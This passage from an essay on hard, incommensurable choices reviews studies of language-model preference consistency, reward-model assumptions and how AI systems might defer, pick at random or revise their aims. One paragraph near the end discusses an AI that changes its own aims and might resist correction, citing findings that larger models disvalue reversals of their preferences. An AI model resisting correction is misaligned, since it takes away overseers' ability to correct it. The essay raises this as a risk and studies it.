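| A-plus or B | 50% | 75% |
| B-plus or A | 50% | 75% |
| A or B | 50% | 50% |
| A-plus or B-plus | 50% | 50% |

No utilities can describe her correctly. The fit gives her a moderate preference for A-plus over B that she doesn't have, and it underestimates her preference for A-plus over A, which is absolute. If the outcomes can differ in how noisy they are, treating both maps as very noisy improves the fit slightly, but the model then predicts that she will choose the better map over the ordinary one only about two times in three.

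The low rate of cycles is good evidence that large models don't settle many gaps at random. They might still have gaps and settle them in a consistent but arbitrary way, like the agent that chooses alphabetically.

### The same question in a school essay

If a model has a fixed rate of exchange between two goods, that rate should not depend on what the model is writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) with more than 1.2 million choices by five models. About half the choices were between countries, on questions such as which is more democratic or has "better vibes". The rest were between two of 50 outcomes like those in the earlier study. Each question came either on its own or as part of a task to write a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The model could reason for a few hundred words before choosing A or B.

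The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

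The researchers measured the exchange rate between two outcomes by setting the utility of "no change" at zero and dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. For each model and pair of outcomes, they compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest. In the median pair, the largest was 1.69 times the smallest for Llama 8B and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average over the five models was 2.47. The exchange rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

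Some of this spread would appear even if context made no difference, because the largest of five noisy estimates is always above the smallest. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it. In the country questions, changing the context made a significant difference to one model's choices in 37% of tests, while only rewording the question did so in 10%.

Trhlik and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a single exchange rate in these models, but they don't show that any two outcomes are unranked. One could say, as with Wang's ensemble, that a model prefers one outcome to another only if it ranks them the same way in all five contexts. But the ensemble's weightings are supposed to be permissible, and nobody has argued that the way a model ranks deaths in a Reddit post is a reasonable way to rank them. The model may also be guessing what readers of each kind of text expect, and the study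 did not try to separate this from a change in its preferences.

### One step better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) came closer to testing for gaps. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, by varying a single property such as the depth of a recession. They checked these sets for ambiguous steps and kept 100. Models then compared every version with 30 other statements, twenty times each.

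If a model prefers the fourth version to some statement, it should also prefer the fifth, which is better. The researchers counted the comparisons in which a model's rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell from one version to the next. This held in an average of only 59.5% of comparisons, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. The models could recognise the better versions, since they picked the higher of two versions from the same ladder about 97% of the time.

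Larger models did not do consistently better. Letting a model reason first usually helped, but not always:

| Model | Never fell, without reasoning | Never fell, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues call these failures incoherence, but a choice does not always express a preference. The trader has no preference between the map and either painting, so she could choose her painting over the map today and the map over a better painting tomorrow without contradicting herself. Forced answers can therefore hide the lack of a preference, as in the 2025 study, or make it look like a contradiction.

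A model can also easily pass the test for the wrong reason, because a rate that stays constant never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were nearly flat. Even the best version of an outcome may have been clearly worse than many of the statements it was compared with, or the model may have had gaps that it always settled the same way. The first explanation is more likely where a model is decisive for good reason, but the choices alone aren't enough to confirm it.

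Models did worst on religion and personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. One might also expect incommensurable options on these subjects, but only three ladders were about personal freedom and only one was about religion.

All three studies required the model to answer A or B. A better test could follow Messerli and Reuter's questionnaire about careers, which let people answer "neither". A model would show the pattern in the small-improvement argument if it answered "neither", gave the same answer after a small improvement to one option, and still ranked the improved option above the original. A single "neither" would prove little, because developers often train models not to take sides on sensitive questions, and a model might also give that answer because it lacks information.

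### People who have to choose between two replies

Developers also train language models on forced choices. In a common method, people read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score, r, that fits their choices:

P(first reply chosen) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If 60% of people choose the first reply, its score should be about 0.41 higher than the second's. Developers then train the language model to write replies with high scores.

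Suppose one reply to a frightened patient is blunt and informative, the other is gentle and vague, and people split evenly between them. The reward model gives both replies the same score, whether everyone thought them equally good, half strongly favoured each, or everyone was torn and picked at random. Adding one useful sentence to the gentle reply would give it the higher score, though people who were torn would probably still be torn.

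Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, set out what such methods assume about a person. In their model, people have several priorities, each with its own authority, and the model keeps the support for each option separate. If the total support is small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large but the two sides are close, she is in conflict. Here are three choices about whom or what a runaway trolley should spare, with invented numbers:

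| Choice | Support for first | Support for second | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Indifference |
| Your mother or an old sandwich | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Your mother |

The table counts a total below 0.25 as indifference, and a difference of less than a quarter of the total as conflict. A standard reward model uses only the difference, so it treats the first two choices as similar near-ties. Flanigan and Si prove that the usual statistical models, including those behind reward models and the 2025 study, are the special case in which both thresholds are zero and a person can judge each choice without considering any other.

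Their rule for conflict also matches Wang's ensemble. With a threshold of a quarter, one option wins exactly when it would still win under any change of up to 25% in each priority's weight. Your mother loses to the strangers if the weight on family falls and the weight on numbers rises by a quarter each, so that choice is a conflict.

Forced choices can miss some priorities. Suppose someone has two identical goods to give to two people and wants each person to get one. When asked who should get the first good, she has no answer, because it depends on who gets the second. If one of the two is her cousin, whom she slightly favours, her answers will show only that preference, and a system that learns from them will give the cousin both goods.

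### Letting people say they are undecided

Some evidence suggests that people experience this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people decided who should get a kidney and explained their reasoning aloud. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependant and one who would live longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 showed signs of indecision at least once, and eight did so in at least two of their three choices. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common when anyone thinks aloud, so the count of 18 is probably too high. In another kidney experiment, by McElfresh and colleagues, people often chose an "undecided" option when they had one. Neither result shows whether the options were incommensurable or people just didn't know which was better.

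To find out whether such answers are useful, Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities and had a program learn how much weight each person gave them. The table shows the program's error after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2, for people who were moderately prone to indecision:

| What the program learned from | Error |
|---|---|
| All answers, including "undecided" | 0.014 |
| Forced answers, with only random noise | 0.16 |
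| Decisive answers only, discarding the rest | 0.34 |

With "undecided" answers, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask a person. These answers help by showing that the two sides nearly balance, whereas a choice shows only which side outweighs the other. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no further difference.

The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but real people might say "undecided" to save effort. Forced answers also did little damage to ordinary decisions. Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled their indecision by tossing a coin, following their top priority or favouring whoever was most like them. The resulting rules lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake on average, and between 17% and 39% in the worst cases.

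Better weights also don't remove the hard choices. A program can learn someone's weights from her reports of conflict, then use those weights to pick a winner in the cases where she was torn. Flanigan and Si don't claim that she would most prefer the resulting rule. They show how a system could keep a record of the conflicts instead, though it would still have to do something when one came up.

### Giving the choice back

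In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that designers build machines that can recognise hard choices and return them to people. She reasons that choosing between options on a par requires a commitment, which a machine can't make for a person.

The proposal is most attractive when a model gives advice. If someone asks whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist, the model can describe what each life would offer, say that it finds neither better, and leave the decision to her, since it is her life.

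Leaving these choices to a person is harder when a model carries out long tasks alone. Suppose a hospital asks a model to write next year's staff rota, and it finds 200 conflicts between people's family commitments and their need for rest. If it sent all 200 to a manager, the manager would soon start approving its proposals without reading them. A person would have approved every choice without committing to any of them. It is also not clear that the manager should decide, rather than the nurses who will work the nights.

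Bryce Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits in Artificial Intelligence* that parity sets a hard limit on what AI can do in decision-making, because AI cannot and should not resolve some choices.

The first of these two claims depends on Chang's theory. If a choice is hard because of ignorance, a machine with more information might settle it. If the options are incomparable, or the difficulty comes from a vague word, Chang allows people to pick, and a machine can pick as well as anyone. Even if the options are on a par, a machine could choose one, record its choice and act on it consistently from then on, and Broome thinks people need to do no more than that. Goodman's claim holds only if resolving a choice means creating a new reason by an act of will, and if machines have no will.

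It is easier to defend the claim that AI *should not* resolve certain choices, and this claim doesn't require parity. A patient can reasonably want to choose between surgery and medication herself, even if a machine can identify which is better for her. But her right to decide covers only her own life, so it doesn't help settle the rota.

### Deferring, picking and changing one's aims

Wang calls the remaining difficulty the Resolution Problem. Even if engineers solve the Identification Problem and a system can tell when a choice is hard, it can only pick an option arbitrarily. It lacks the autonomy to resolve the choice by changing its aims, as people sometimes do. In response, he considers having the system defer to a person, pick at random or revise its own aims.

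Deferring to a person takes time, and there is none when a car is about to overtake a cyclist. Deferring also gives the system some influence over the answer, because it has to describe the options to the person. A model whose exchange rates between goods shift between a school essay and a news article may also describe the options differently in each context.

Picking at random is quick, and it never produces a wrong result if both options are permissible. A system that remembers what it has declined can also avoid the trader's losses. But random picking treats like cases differently. Suppose a model advises thousands of landlords on whether to evict tenants who are behind with their rent, and picks at random whenever it finds the case hard. Two families in the same position could get different outcomes purely by chance. The developers could make the model pick the same way every time, but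 they would then be imposing a ranking where there was none, and ought to say so.

A system that revised its own aims would come closest to what Sartre's student did, if he came to care more about his mother than the war. Wang asks whether people should want this, even if it became possible. Developers test a system's aims before release, and those tests would be less useful if the system could change its aims afterwards. It might also resist correction. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. The researchers stress that this doesn't show models act to prevent such changes, but a system that had chosen its own aims might have more reason to. It could also fill gaps that designers had left for safety, such as the one in Thornley's shutdown proposal.

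I think picking at random is the best of the three for small choices that affect only the user, and deferring is best for serious choices when there is time. Neither is satisfactory for serious choices that a system has to make quickly or in large numbers. People would have to settle those in advance, as with the car.

### Saying that a choice is hard

A model can easily write that a decision was agonising and that it regrets what it gave up. It has learned from many descriptions of people making such decisions, so it could write this whether or not it had lost anything.

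Trhlik and colleagues give a reason to be wary of such language. The models hedged most in their reasoning when they received a question without a writing task. They then reached a verdict only in the final third of their reasoning, compared with about halfway through when they were writing a news article. How hard a choice sounds therefore depends partly on the kind of text the model is producing. But people also hedge more in some settings than others, and the evidence that the kidney participants felt torn came largely from how they spoke.

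Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. For larger models, these predicted utilities matched the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. So a model may still contain information about the value of an outcome it rejects. On some views of the mind, an attitude is whatever state plays the right role. If information about the rejected outcome's value led the model to make amends, or to look for a way to avoid the same conflict next time, someone who holds such a view could call that regret.

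Keeping a record of a rejected value, and even acting on it, would be a loss to a language model only if things can go better or worse for it. A route planner also stores the score of the road it didn't take, but nobody thinks it has lost anything, because nothing is good or bad for a route planner. Neither a model's choices nor its internal activity can settle whether things can go better or worse for it, because both could be the same in a system with no interests.

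Researchers can at least check whether a model's reports match its behaviour. If a model rates a choice as hard, a trivial improvement to one option should not decide its answer, and it should still rate the choice as hard when the same choice comes up in a news article. A model that passed both tests would be a more trustworthy adviser. We still wouldn't know whether it had lost anything, but if it ranked Elena second, she would be owed the same either way.
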